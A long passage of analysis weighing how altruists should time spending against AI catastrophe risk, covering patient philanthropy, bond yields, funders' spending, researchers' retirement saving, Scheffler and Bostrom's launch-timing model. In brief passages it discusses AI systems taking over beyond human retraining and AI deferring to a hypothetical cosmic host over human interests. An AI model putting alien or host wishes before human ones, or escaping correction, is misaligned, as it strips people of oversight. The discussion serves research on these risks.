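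Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, goes beyond cooperation and recommends some deference to a "cosmic host", meaning whoever has the most influence at the largest scale. This could be galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. Its members might have developed shared norms, and we might have moral and practical reasons to respect them, as a guest has reasons to follow house rules. Bostrom therefore suggests building superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen". He thinks it could be easier to give it modest, easily satisfied goals than to align it fully with human wishes, which overlaps with Finnveden's hope for diminishing returns.

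A host may exist without having any norms that we could discover. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, lists the assumptions behind such norms, among them that advanced civilisations are rational, can coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos, and that these preferences bind us and are discoverable by a superintelligence. If each of these five had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be only about 33%. Civilisations might instead hide from one another, lose interest in expanding, or stay dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If one civilisation can impose a rule on all the others with almost no effort, the rule is domination rather than a shared norm.

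The critique also reports early tests on current AI models. Different companies' models had distinct attitudes to these questions, but they kept a human-centred outlook that written principles did not easily shift. This is mildly reassuring for people who fear that AI systems will abandon human interests for those of hypothetical aliens, but discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI systems good cosmic citizens through a written constitution.

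Deferring to the host could also go badly wrong. Bostrom notes that most of the host's members might prefer our attempt at alignment to fail if they are products of failed alignment and such failures usually lead to the same goal. He also argues that the host would probably dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. Someone who took this argument seriously might oppose a pause that would save humanity.

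Finnveden also warns that an AI system might learn too much about distant civilisations too soon. This could undermine cooperation across the universe, which may depend on the same kind of ignorance as mutual insurance. Two farmers can agree to insure each other while neither knows whose harvest will fail, but they can't once one of them knows.

### Choosing between them

The table uses the pessimistic odds from the last section, with 25% for outcome C, 20% for D and 5% for E. The percentages are upper limits on the chance that the work matters in these outcomes, because the work also has to succeed.

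| Work | Where it helps | Chance of those outcomes | Cost of a first step | Main risk of backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits for misaligned AI | C, D | 45% | A small research team | Distorted concern for humans |
| Preventing vast suffering | C, D | 45% | A small research team | A surrogate goal that attracts more threats |
| Letters to AI | D | 20% | Almost nothing | AI systems that suspect every test |
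| Records on the Moon | E | 5% | About $1 million | Finders who bring people back to a miserable life |
| Distant cooperation | C, D | 45% | A few theorists | AI systems that put alien wishes before human ones |

Trait research looks like the best of the five for the donor. Researchers can start with existing models and find out fairly soon whether a trait persists when circumstances change, and the results may help to keep AI under control. Finnveden thinks all of these fallbacks are significantly worse than building AI that people can align and correct. The donor's original plan for AI research therefore still comes first, unless it has become much harder to improve.

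Work on suffering needs many of the same experiments, and it deserves priority if the donor thinks the worst futures are many times worse than extinction. However, only a small part of the 45% would involve suffering on that scale. Distant cooperation could matter more than everything else in the table if its theory is right, because it would affect places that nobody from Earth can reach. For now the theory is too uncertain to justify more than further study, and it certainly doesn't justify training AI systems to obey a cosmic host. Letters are cheap but have little chance of working.

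Altruists have to finish any work on an AI system's traits before it takes over, because nobody will be able to retrain it afterwards. People can wait for cheaper rockets and better discs before putting a record on the Moon, although Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the longer they wait, the more likely the catastrophe is to come first.

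## Whether altruists should spend now or save

The donor could invest the million dollars in shares instead of spending it this year, so that somebody could later spend a larger sum on seeds, AI research or a cause nobody has thought of yet. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has made the best-known case for this approach, called patient philanthropy. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*.

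A larger sum in the future won't necessarily do more good, because doing good may also become more expensive. Trammell's main argument is that patient altruists can benefit from other savers' impatience. Investments pay a return partly because savers are impatient and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they want compensation for waiting. An altruist who gives equal weight to people at every date receives that compensation without sharing the impatience. In the Ramsey rule, the return on savings is the compensation for impatience plus an allowance for people getting richer. If impatience accounts for 1 percentage point of the return, waiting a century multiplies the good a donation does by about 2.7, far less than the 130-fold growth in the money.

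Whether a patient donor should save also depends on how impatient other donors are. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who support the same cause and differ only in how much they discount the future. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it. The patient funder waits because the cause already gets more money in the early years than a patient person would choose. The impatient funder knows this and spends even faster. A law that forces charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year would therefore greatly harm a small patient funder, in the limit almost as much as confiscating its money.

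In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves if they wanted to. Waiting might also save fewer lives. At 7% a year, $10 billion becomes $8.68 trillion in a century. But if today's poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, so the money would save about 1.2 million lives. The original $10 billion would save 1.8 million lives if spent today at $5,500 a life. Trammell replied that altruists should do what is best for people and their descendants together, which means being more patient than the people themselves. He added that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better than now, not that the wait should be 100 years.

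Few donors have tried saving to give later. In 2021 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million and planned to make it an independent charity over ten years. The fund is still running, and Founders Pledge has produced an impact report on it for 2025.

### What a risk of catastrophe does to savings

If the donor invests $1 million at 5% a year after inflation, it becomes $2.65 million in 20 years. With a hazard rate of 3% a year, there is a 55% chance that anyone will be around to spend it, so the expected sum is $1.46 million. With a hazard rate of 6%, the expected sum is $0.80 million, and the donor would do better to give now. The expected sum equals the original $1 million at a hazard rate of about 4.9% a year.

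Michael Dickens, who has written a series of essays on the timing of donations, reached nearly the same rule in 2020 for money that reduces existential risk. In his model, a funder spends everything either now or a century from now, and each unit of spending permanently halves the yearly risk. Giving now lowers the risk a century sooner, but giving later lowers it by more. The funder should give now if the yearly chance of extinction is higher than the rate of return. Dickens converted risk estimates from a database compiled by Michael Aird into yearly probabilities, which averaged 0.23% and went no higher than 0.71%. These were well below the rate of return, so under this model the funder should wait.

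Some people who work on AI now give much higher estimates. Nate Soares's figure of more than 50% within a decade implies at least 6.9% a year, well above any ordinary return. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies at least 1.1% a year. Under the simple rule, a donor who puts the risk near that minimum should still wait. Over 20 years at a 5% return, the total risk would have to exceed 62% to cancel the growth. Many people who think AI is dangerous enough to make saving pointless give estimates well below that.

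But the threshold of 4.9% assumes that a dollar does as much good in 20 years as it does now. If recipients get richer and the only gain left from waiting is the 1 percentage point for impatience, a risk of 18% over the 20 years is enough to cancel it. Dickens also found that the answer changes if other people will spend heavily on the problem later. If the risk is 0.2% a year, halving it costs $10 million, and $1 trillion of other people's money will arrive a century from now, waiting is better only if the return is above 5.5%. If halving the risk costs $100 billion, the return only has to be above 1.2%. Waiting is also less attractive if the benefits of reducing risk fade after a century instead of lasting for ever.

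The rule is misleading for the seeds. A catastrophe in 2040 would prevent the donor from buying seeds in 2046, but it would also leave nobody to plant seeds bought in 2026. Whichever year the donor pays for the store, it helps only if people are still here in 2526, so the danger in the next 20 years reduces the value of both plans by the same proportion. Waiting is therefore better, because $2.65 million buys a better store than $1 million does. The exceptions are varieties that farmers will lose before 2046, and a superintelligence that makes the seeds obsolete. But if the seeds become obsolete by 2046, the donor who waited can still spend the $2.65 million on something else, whereas the donor who bought seeds in 2026 has already spent the money.

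A high risk is therefore a reason to spend sooner on projects that bring benefits soon, such as bed nets, or that reduce the risk itself, but not on projects that pay off only in a distant human future.

### Research with an unknown deadline

AI safety research is the clearest case for spending soon, because it has to be finished before a dangerous system exists. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* says its argument may not extend to existential risk, since there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing the risk changes over time. Dickens built a second model for this problem. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough research by then; otherwise, everyone lives and the donors can spend what is left.

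The date of AGI and the amount of safety research needed are both unknown, so Dickens models each with a log-normal distribution, which allows for values many times larger than the median. He also assumes that money turns into research instantly, that there is only one possible extinction event, and that donors want to fund only safety research before AGI. The table gives the best spending rates in the model.

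| Median date for AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of capital a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Peaks at about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the spending remains surprisingly slow. Even donors who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years keep about 60% of their initial capital unspent through the decade, before counting investment growth.

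Those low rates depend on a questionable assumption about what donors value. The model values survival at the logarithm of the money donors have left, and extinction at zero. A donor who spends almost everything and prevents extinction therefore scores poorly, although the survival of eight billion people should matter far more than the size of a foundation's endowment. An earlier draft of the model gave no value to leftover money, and the best plan in some cases was to spend everything.

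Another problem is that the model's recommendation can depend on the unit used to measure money. Suppose donors with $1 billion can spend $500 million for a 50% chance of survival, or $900 million for a 55% chance. If we measure the leftover money in dollars, the expected scores are 10.0 and 10.1, so spending more is better. If we measure it in millions of dollars, the scores are 3.1 and 2.5, so spending less is better. Changing the unit on a logarithmic scale normally adds the same amount to every outcome, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but here extinction scores zero whatever the unit. The model therefore supports spending faster when timelines are short, but not any particular rate.

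Dickens's donors also don't know whether AGI is close. Tristan Cook and a colleague modelled a case in which donors get a warning, or "fire alarm", and can then spend the rest of their money. That would favour saving, particularly if research is more productive by then. Cook says Trammell found a subtle problem in how he and his colleague had implemented this, and that he hasn't computed the corrected results.

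### What the money could buy later

A donor who saves has to guess what money will be good for once AI does most of the work. In ScienceMon (2025), *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist who had pledged part of his income to charity reasoned that if superintelligence goes badly, he won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need his help much. He concluded that he should give to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might take most people's jobs without killing them. Billions of people could then need help while owners of capital got richer, and a donor who had saved could do a great deal for those in need. Cook guessed that money will probably be useless, because he expects humans to lose control or die out, and because people may not keep their current wealth even in a good future.

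William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that donors should spend most of their money between those extremes, when AI is transforming the economy but people can still influence what happens. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow, plausibly 10 to 100 times, and that AGI isn't a hard deadline for giving. By then, donors could also pay for AI systems to do research that today depends on a few hundred specialists. They describe this work as early-stage.

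In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill's draft has a large donor giving away about 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. She thinks it should be 30–50%. Much of the disagreement is about other donors. Many future philanthropists already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as that of anyone who invests in AI now. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, others will be giving $1 trillion that year, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

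Her calculation assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding. That makes sense if the same opportunities exist at both dates and donors fund the best ones first. Suppose the donor's money and total funding both grow tenfold, and there is an 80% chance that the donor can still spend the money usefully. Waiting is then worth 10 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.8 times as much as giving now. But if AI systems let each dollar buy five times as much research, waiting is worth 4 times as much as giving now. So MacAskill's case depends more on AI labour being cheap, trustworthy and available before the danger arrives than on high returns, which other donors will also earn.

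Carol N doubts that last part. MacAskill suggests that a donor might even hand the running of a foundation to an aligned AI system, and she replies that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. She adds that new organisations need years to find out what works and earn people's trust, however much money they have. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N thinks ordinary grants already do much of this, because they get organisations started.

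Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and founded the policy non-profit Balsa Research, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the money has grown, people will either be dead or have lost, or they will be winning and have plenty of funding. Investing in AI may also bring the danger sooner. The dispute partly reflects different aims, since Mowshowitz is mainly trying to get humanity past the risk of extinction. Carol N points out that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he expects good opportunities to remain after that risk has passed.

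Altruists might also be wrong to plan for short timelines. People often argue that altruists should act as if AI will arrive soon, because few others are working on the problem and early efforts count for more. In a rough 2026 note, two researchers at Forethought partly disagree. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better, and both researchers expect a better future if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a few people are less likely to seize power. One estimates that the future saved would be 29% more valuable, and the other 54%. A donation that would cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good.

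They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train people. They suggest that funders plan for dates nearer 2035, and that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan for 2045. The multipliers come from probabilities that one of the two calls "illegible guesses", so the distinction between money and labour is more useful than the percentages. Donors also need to consider how likely each date is, which the note does not cover.

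### What bond prices show

When Forethought talks of 10-fold to 100-fold returns, it assumes that investors haven't yet allowed for transformative AI. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed checking this with real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract lenders, so long-term real rates should rise. The three economists supported the link with evidence from many countries that rates are higher where people expect faster growth. Since long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI, friendly or hostile, within about 30 years.

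The test is much better at detecting confident expectations than modest ones. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. If everybody were sure that AI would make them ten times richer in 20 years than they would otherwise be, the 20-year rate would rise by 11.5 percentage points. A 10% chance of that gain would raise it by about half a point, and a 20% chance of extinction would raise it by 1.1 points. Changes that small are hard to separate from the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Low rates in 2023 were therefore evidence against a consensus among investors that AI would soon transform everything, but not against investors believing there was a one-in-ten chance of it.

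Critics also doubt that markets would get this right. An investor who correctly predicts extinction can't profit after it happens, and a bet on higher interest rates over 30 years can lose money for long periods. The reply is that investors don't have to wait for extinction, because they profit as soon as others adopt their view, though this requires others to do so in time.

In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi instead measured how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell on average, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model of saving, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Greater uncertainty about growth didn't seem to explain the fall.

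If each release had persuaded investors that superintelligence was close, yields would have risen instead. But there were few releases, and other news affects bonds in the same weeks. Investors also expect new models, so a good one that falls short of expectations could lower yields even if everybody thinks AI is very important. The standard economic model also treats the whole population as a single saver, but people who expect AI to enrich shareholders and take their own jobs may save more, which pushes rates down.

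If the market is right, the first premise of the sceptical argument is weaker than AI researchers think, and the donor can expect ordinary returns. If it is wrong, a donor who realises this early could make a lot of money but may have little time to spend it.

### How fast funders are spending

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has decided to spend faster. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. One $10 million grant, for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

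Coefficient Giving has two reasons for spending now. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, though the head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if it doesn't. Much more money may also be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan if they are to use later donations well. A grant now helps them prepare, so it is worth more to them than the same grant in two years. This resembles MacAskill's advice to spend now on what will make later giving more effective, but Coefficient Giving is spending at a far higher rate than he suggests.

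Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be about $40 billion annually, only part of it for AI safety. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's total giving for 2026, on all causes, is about $2 billion. On Dickens's analysis, such a large increase in other people's later spending favours giving now. The main obstacle is a shortage of staff time, which Coefficient Giving says limits it more than anything else.

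The OpenAI Foundation, whose stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth more than $150 billion, has moved more slowly. It has committed to giving away $25 billion without setting a date, and planned to give at least $1 billion in its first full year. Its first programme was a much smaller $50 million fund for community groups. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 208 organisations shared $40.5 million in December 2025, and the foundation added another $50 million for 2026.

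A critic on the EA Forum argued that this is far too slow whatever happens to AI. If OpenAI keeps growing, the foundation can give away billions and still get richer. If OpenAI builds something that transforms the world, the foundation will be enormously wealthy but will no longer matter. If the shares crash, it will lose money it could have spent. The critic wanted the foundation to spend the whole $25 billion within two years.

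One reader answered that charities might prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 today. Another pointed out how hard it is to give away billions well. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and passed $1 billion in a single year for the first time in 2025. The second reader proposed a public target of 5% of assets a year by 2028, which would be $7.5 billion on the original valuation. That seems more realistic than $25 billion in two years, because Coefficient Giving is already short of staff while spending much less. But the critic is right about the crash, since a charity that keeps nearly all its wealth in one company takes a risk that an ordinary patient funder would avoid. It could sell some shares without giving the money away at once.

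### How AI safety researchers save for retirement

Saving for retirement involves a similar calculation over a shorter period. In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how they were saving, and Mint summarises their answers.

| Expert | Estimate of the danger | Saving for retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century on the present course | Continues |
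| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Continues |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Stopped |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time on it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Unchanged |

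Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the highest estimate, a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, and still pays as much as he can into his pension. He explains in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) that he would prefer not to be poor in the remaining 0.1% of futures. He has more reason to save than that, because if the risk is the same every year, his estimate still gives him a 25% chance of being alive in 20 years. The exact number shouldn't carry much weight, though, since Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as 99.99%, which would make survival ten times less likely.

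Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, is more worried about his income. He expects superintelligence to destroy many jobs, so he is saving while he still has a salary. About half his portfolio is reportedly in global index funds, and he also holds shares in AI infrastructure and memory-chip companies. If AI matters less than he thinks, he will lose money on those shares but have many more years of earnings to make up for it. The simple interest-rate argument leaves out savers like him, who respond to the prospect of powerful AI by saving more.

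Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He stopped when he left Google, long before the recent jump in AI capabilities. Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, has made larger changes. Ημέρα reports that he turned down well-paid work at technology companies and chose not to have children.

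Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, repeats in *AI* a well-known story that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. Nuclear war didn't come, and anyone who had followed their example would have reached old age with less money, though that doesn't prove the planners misjudged the odds. Mowshowitz still plans for retirement, partly for his family's security and peace of mind.

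Six interviews can't show how AI researchers in general behave, as Business Insider warned its readers, and all six people were already known for working on AI safety. The interviews also can't show that estimates of doom determine saving, since the two people with the highest estimates both continue to save and the one with the lowest saves more. Income, age, children and tax rules also affect pension saving, and most Americans can withdraw the money early at a cost if they change their minds. Finding out whether fear of AI reduces saving would require comparing researchers with people of similar age and pay in other fields, and following both groups as forecasts change.

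## Reasons to plan that do not depend on the size of the future

Few people who plant oak trees or look for a cure for cancer have estimated how many humans will live in the next billion years. Others reject such estimates, either because nobody can know the numbers or because they think we owe nothing to people who may never exist. A donor who agrees with them needs a different reason to care about the year 2526, and some of the proposed reasons apply only to the nearer future.

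### If nobody came after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in his lectures *The Afterlife* (later the book *Death and the Afterlife*), asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives other people live on Earth after we die.

Doomsday wouldn't shorten our own lives, yet Scheffler expects that most of us would be appalled and would lose interest in much of what we do. Cancer research would suffer because a cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. The same goes for much of science, political reform and environmental protection, and both reasons apply to the donor's seed store. Scheffler also thinks people would be less willing to have children.

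The asteroid scenario is horrifying partly because people we love are killed, so Scheffler also considers one in which nobody has to die early. He borrows it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for over 25 years. The species will end with the people already alive. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread through such a world. Everyone alive today will die before long, and governments don't treat that as an emergency, but the end of all births would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in some respects, it matters more to us that strangers will be born than that we and our families survive.

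Scheffler argues that people would find the prospect of an infertile world terrible even if robots could nurse the youngest of them in old age. This is his reply to a cynic who might say that the youngest people are only worried about who will nurse them.

Some things would stay important even if humanity faced extinction. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship might matter even more, although friends also need something worthwhile to do together. Scheffler's oddest exception is games. Extinction can't make it pointless to put a hotel on a Monopoly square, because doing so never mattered outside the game.

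Critics think much more would survive. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, argued that we could go on valuing whatever we value for its own sake, which might include playing the violin or proving a theorem. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, similarly claims that both scenarios might leave value and meaning intact. A cancer researcher could leave the laboratory to look after patients and have just as good a life, while still mourning the cure that nobody will find. Scheffler himself is unsure about scholarship and the arts. All of this is conjecture about how people would feel, and a novel is weak evidence.

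Mark Johnston raised another objection in Boston Review. He compared Scheffler's picture to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on the next. If every generation's work gets its value from the generation after it, the last generation's work is worthless, and so is the work of every generation before it, including ours. Scheffler can avoid this conclusion if work needs only some future, not an endless one, to have value. For example, a cure found in 2050 would be worth finding even if humanity died out in 2500.

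A 2021 review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books uses the name "Alvy Singer problem" for the question of how much future is enough. Alvy is the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. The reviewer thinks we should do enough to give our present aims a hope of success, and leave the rest to later generations. This limit is meant to avoid a difficulty in Ord's reasoning, in which each reduction in risk makes the expected future longer and more valuable, and so seems to justify a still larger sacrifice to protect it.

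The limit is vague, but it is probably well before 2526. It gives the donor a reason to want people around for the next century or two, and to prefer seeds that plant breeders could use by 2100.

### When doom is only possible

The people in Scheffler's scenarios know that the end is coming, whereas people worried about AI face only a chance of it. Suppose a line of cancer research has a 5% chance of leading to a cure after 2060, and AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone before then. The chance of a useful cure falls from 5% to 4%. Researchers already work on ideas whose odds of success differ by much more than that, so the drop would hardly make their work pointless.

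Scheffler distinguishes the claim that our attitudes depend on our confidence in a human future from the claim that the value of our work depends on whether that future actually happens. If the second claim is true, nobody yet knows how much today's work is worth. Its expected value falls as survival becomes less likely, but stays above zero as long as survival is possible.

People's feelings may not follow the odds so closely. David Krueger has reportedly decided not to have children, as Scheffler would expect of someone facing doomsday, but Roman Yampolskiy, who is even more pessimistic, still pays into his pension. Someone who finds it hard to care about their work under such a threat also has a selfish reason to help reduce it, which does not depend on how many people might live in a million years.

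Scheffler's argument therefore supports both preventing extinction and pursuing long projects that already matter to people. It offers little support for writing rules about distant galaxies, unless settling them is already an important part of someone's life.

### Counting only existing people

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson, who defended a utilitarian theory of this general kind, saw nothing bad in everyone choosing not to have children, and concluded that we have no duty to keep the species going. On the strictest version, only people alive now count, so saving 1,000 lives in 2526 has no value unless somebody alive today will still be around to benefit.

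A broader version counts everyone who will in fact live, but doesn't treat it as a loss if there is nobody. This version gives the donor a good reason to fund the seeds. If there are farmers in 2526, a famine would be bad for them. If there are none, the donor has wasted money, but nobody has missed out on a life they were owed.

The broader version has a problem that Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change when people meet and have children, and therefore who is born. After 500 years of cutting emissions, hardly anyone alive would have existed had emissions stayed high, so it is difficult to say that the policy made those people better off. A defender can compare how well people live under each policy, whoever they turn out to be, but this gives up the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody in particular.

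Scott Alexander, who writes a blog on science and philosophy, argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that campaigners made the case for AI safety needlessly hard by first asking people to care about descendants in the year 30,000, when they could have said that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice, because both expect the danger to come within about a century.

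He did find some cases where longtermists would disagree with people who count only those alive today. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and you can either lift a billion people out of it for certain or have a 1% chance of stopping a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. Counting only those alive today, both options are worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would prefer to prevent the war, because it would also stop later generations from being born. Longtermists might also fund efforts to change values slowly, or to add 0.01% a year to economic growth, which would compound for centuries.

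Alexander doubted that such close calls come up often. By his count, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves an expected 7,000 lives. Saving that many people through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million, and he thought the same money spent on existential risk could probably reduce the chance of apocalypse by much more than one in a million.

Spending $1 million on bed nets would save 200 lives. To match that, $1 million of AI safety research would have to produce a one-in-40-million reduction in the chance that all eight billion people now alive die, about three times the reduction assumed in the earlier example. At the same rate, $1 billion would have to reduce that chance by 0.0025 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger at 20% may find that easy to believe, but it is the average effect of the whole billion, and a donor needs to know the effect of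 the next million. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, the required reduction in the risk of a takeover doubles.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who takes AI risk very seriously, was less confident than Alexander. According to Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, he roughly estimated that work on AI risk did about as much good for present beings per dollar as work on animal welfare, and was not clearly better than ordinary global health work. Benjamin Todd commented that the best longtermist projects would become less cost-effective as more money came in. Funding has grown a lot since 2022, but many people now also think the danger is greater. It is reasonable to conclude that existing people have a strong interest in somebody doing AI safety work, but not that spending the donor's next million on it would always benefit them most.

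Lifland's doubt matters because the best cause for people alive today depends on how much a donation reduces a danger, as well as on how many of them it threatens. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest another answer, that people who reject the value of possible future lives might be mistaken and should give those lives a little weight. With a weight of 1%, the research that saved 80,000 expected lives under a time of perils would count as saving about 800. If the danger recurs every century, the research saved only 400, which would count as four. This answer again relies on calculations about future populations, which the donor was trying to avoid.

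In a comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill worried that people who come to care about AI only because it could kill them may notice that aligned AI could also give them very long and happy lives, decide that the risk is worth taking, and try to speed up its development. He added that they would have less reason to worry about AI systems that obey their owners but lock in bad values after everyone now alive has died.

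### When existing people should want superintelligence

Four years later, Bostrom (2026) developed an argument of the kind MacAskill had feared. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today is already going to die.

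Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, better medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever x is below about 97%.

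The 97% limit depends heavily on how far medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year would also reduce the limit, from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years would then count for almost nothing. The inequality also adds up life-years regardless of who gets them, so it would support a launch that was certain to kill 90% of people and gave the other 10% 1,400 years each. Bostrom uses it only as a starting point. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

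The choice is also about when to launch. While people wait, safety research makes the launch less dangerous, but some of them die of other causes. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Bostrom finds that the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

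or no delay at all if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the second row, people stop waiting once the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would then lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year, and a launch would have saved them. Waiting hardly helps if research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast.

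People of different ages would choose different launch dates. With the same 50% risk, falling by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait only about four months. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

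He also thinks safety research will go fastest just after artificial general intelligence becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes, and says the models alone don't support any particular policy.

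The most obvious criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out everybody who hasn't been born. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth more than ten million years of delay. In the second row of the table, people stop waiting after 9.4 years and accept a 19% chance of extinction. The two results are consistent because he changed whose interests count. In a note at the start of the online version, he says he had planned to cover the impersonal perspective too, but set it aside because the text was already so long.

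In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the result in favour of acceleration, even though the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the paper's standpoint as the correct one, but that it might be part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he has a stake in the question as an existing person.

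The standpoint is also unusual in not minding whether later generations exist. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, but someone can care less about later generations and still mind if there are none. A parent who would take a 19% risk with their own life might refuse to take the same risk with the whole human future. Bostrom's models are therefore most useful to people who already defend rapid AI development on the grounds that it could save lives, since he often recommends a pause even on those terms.

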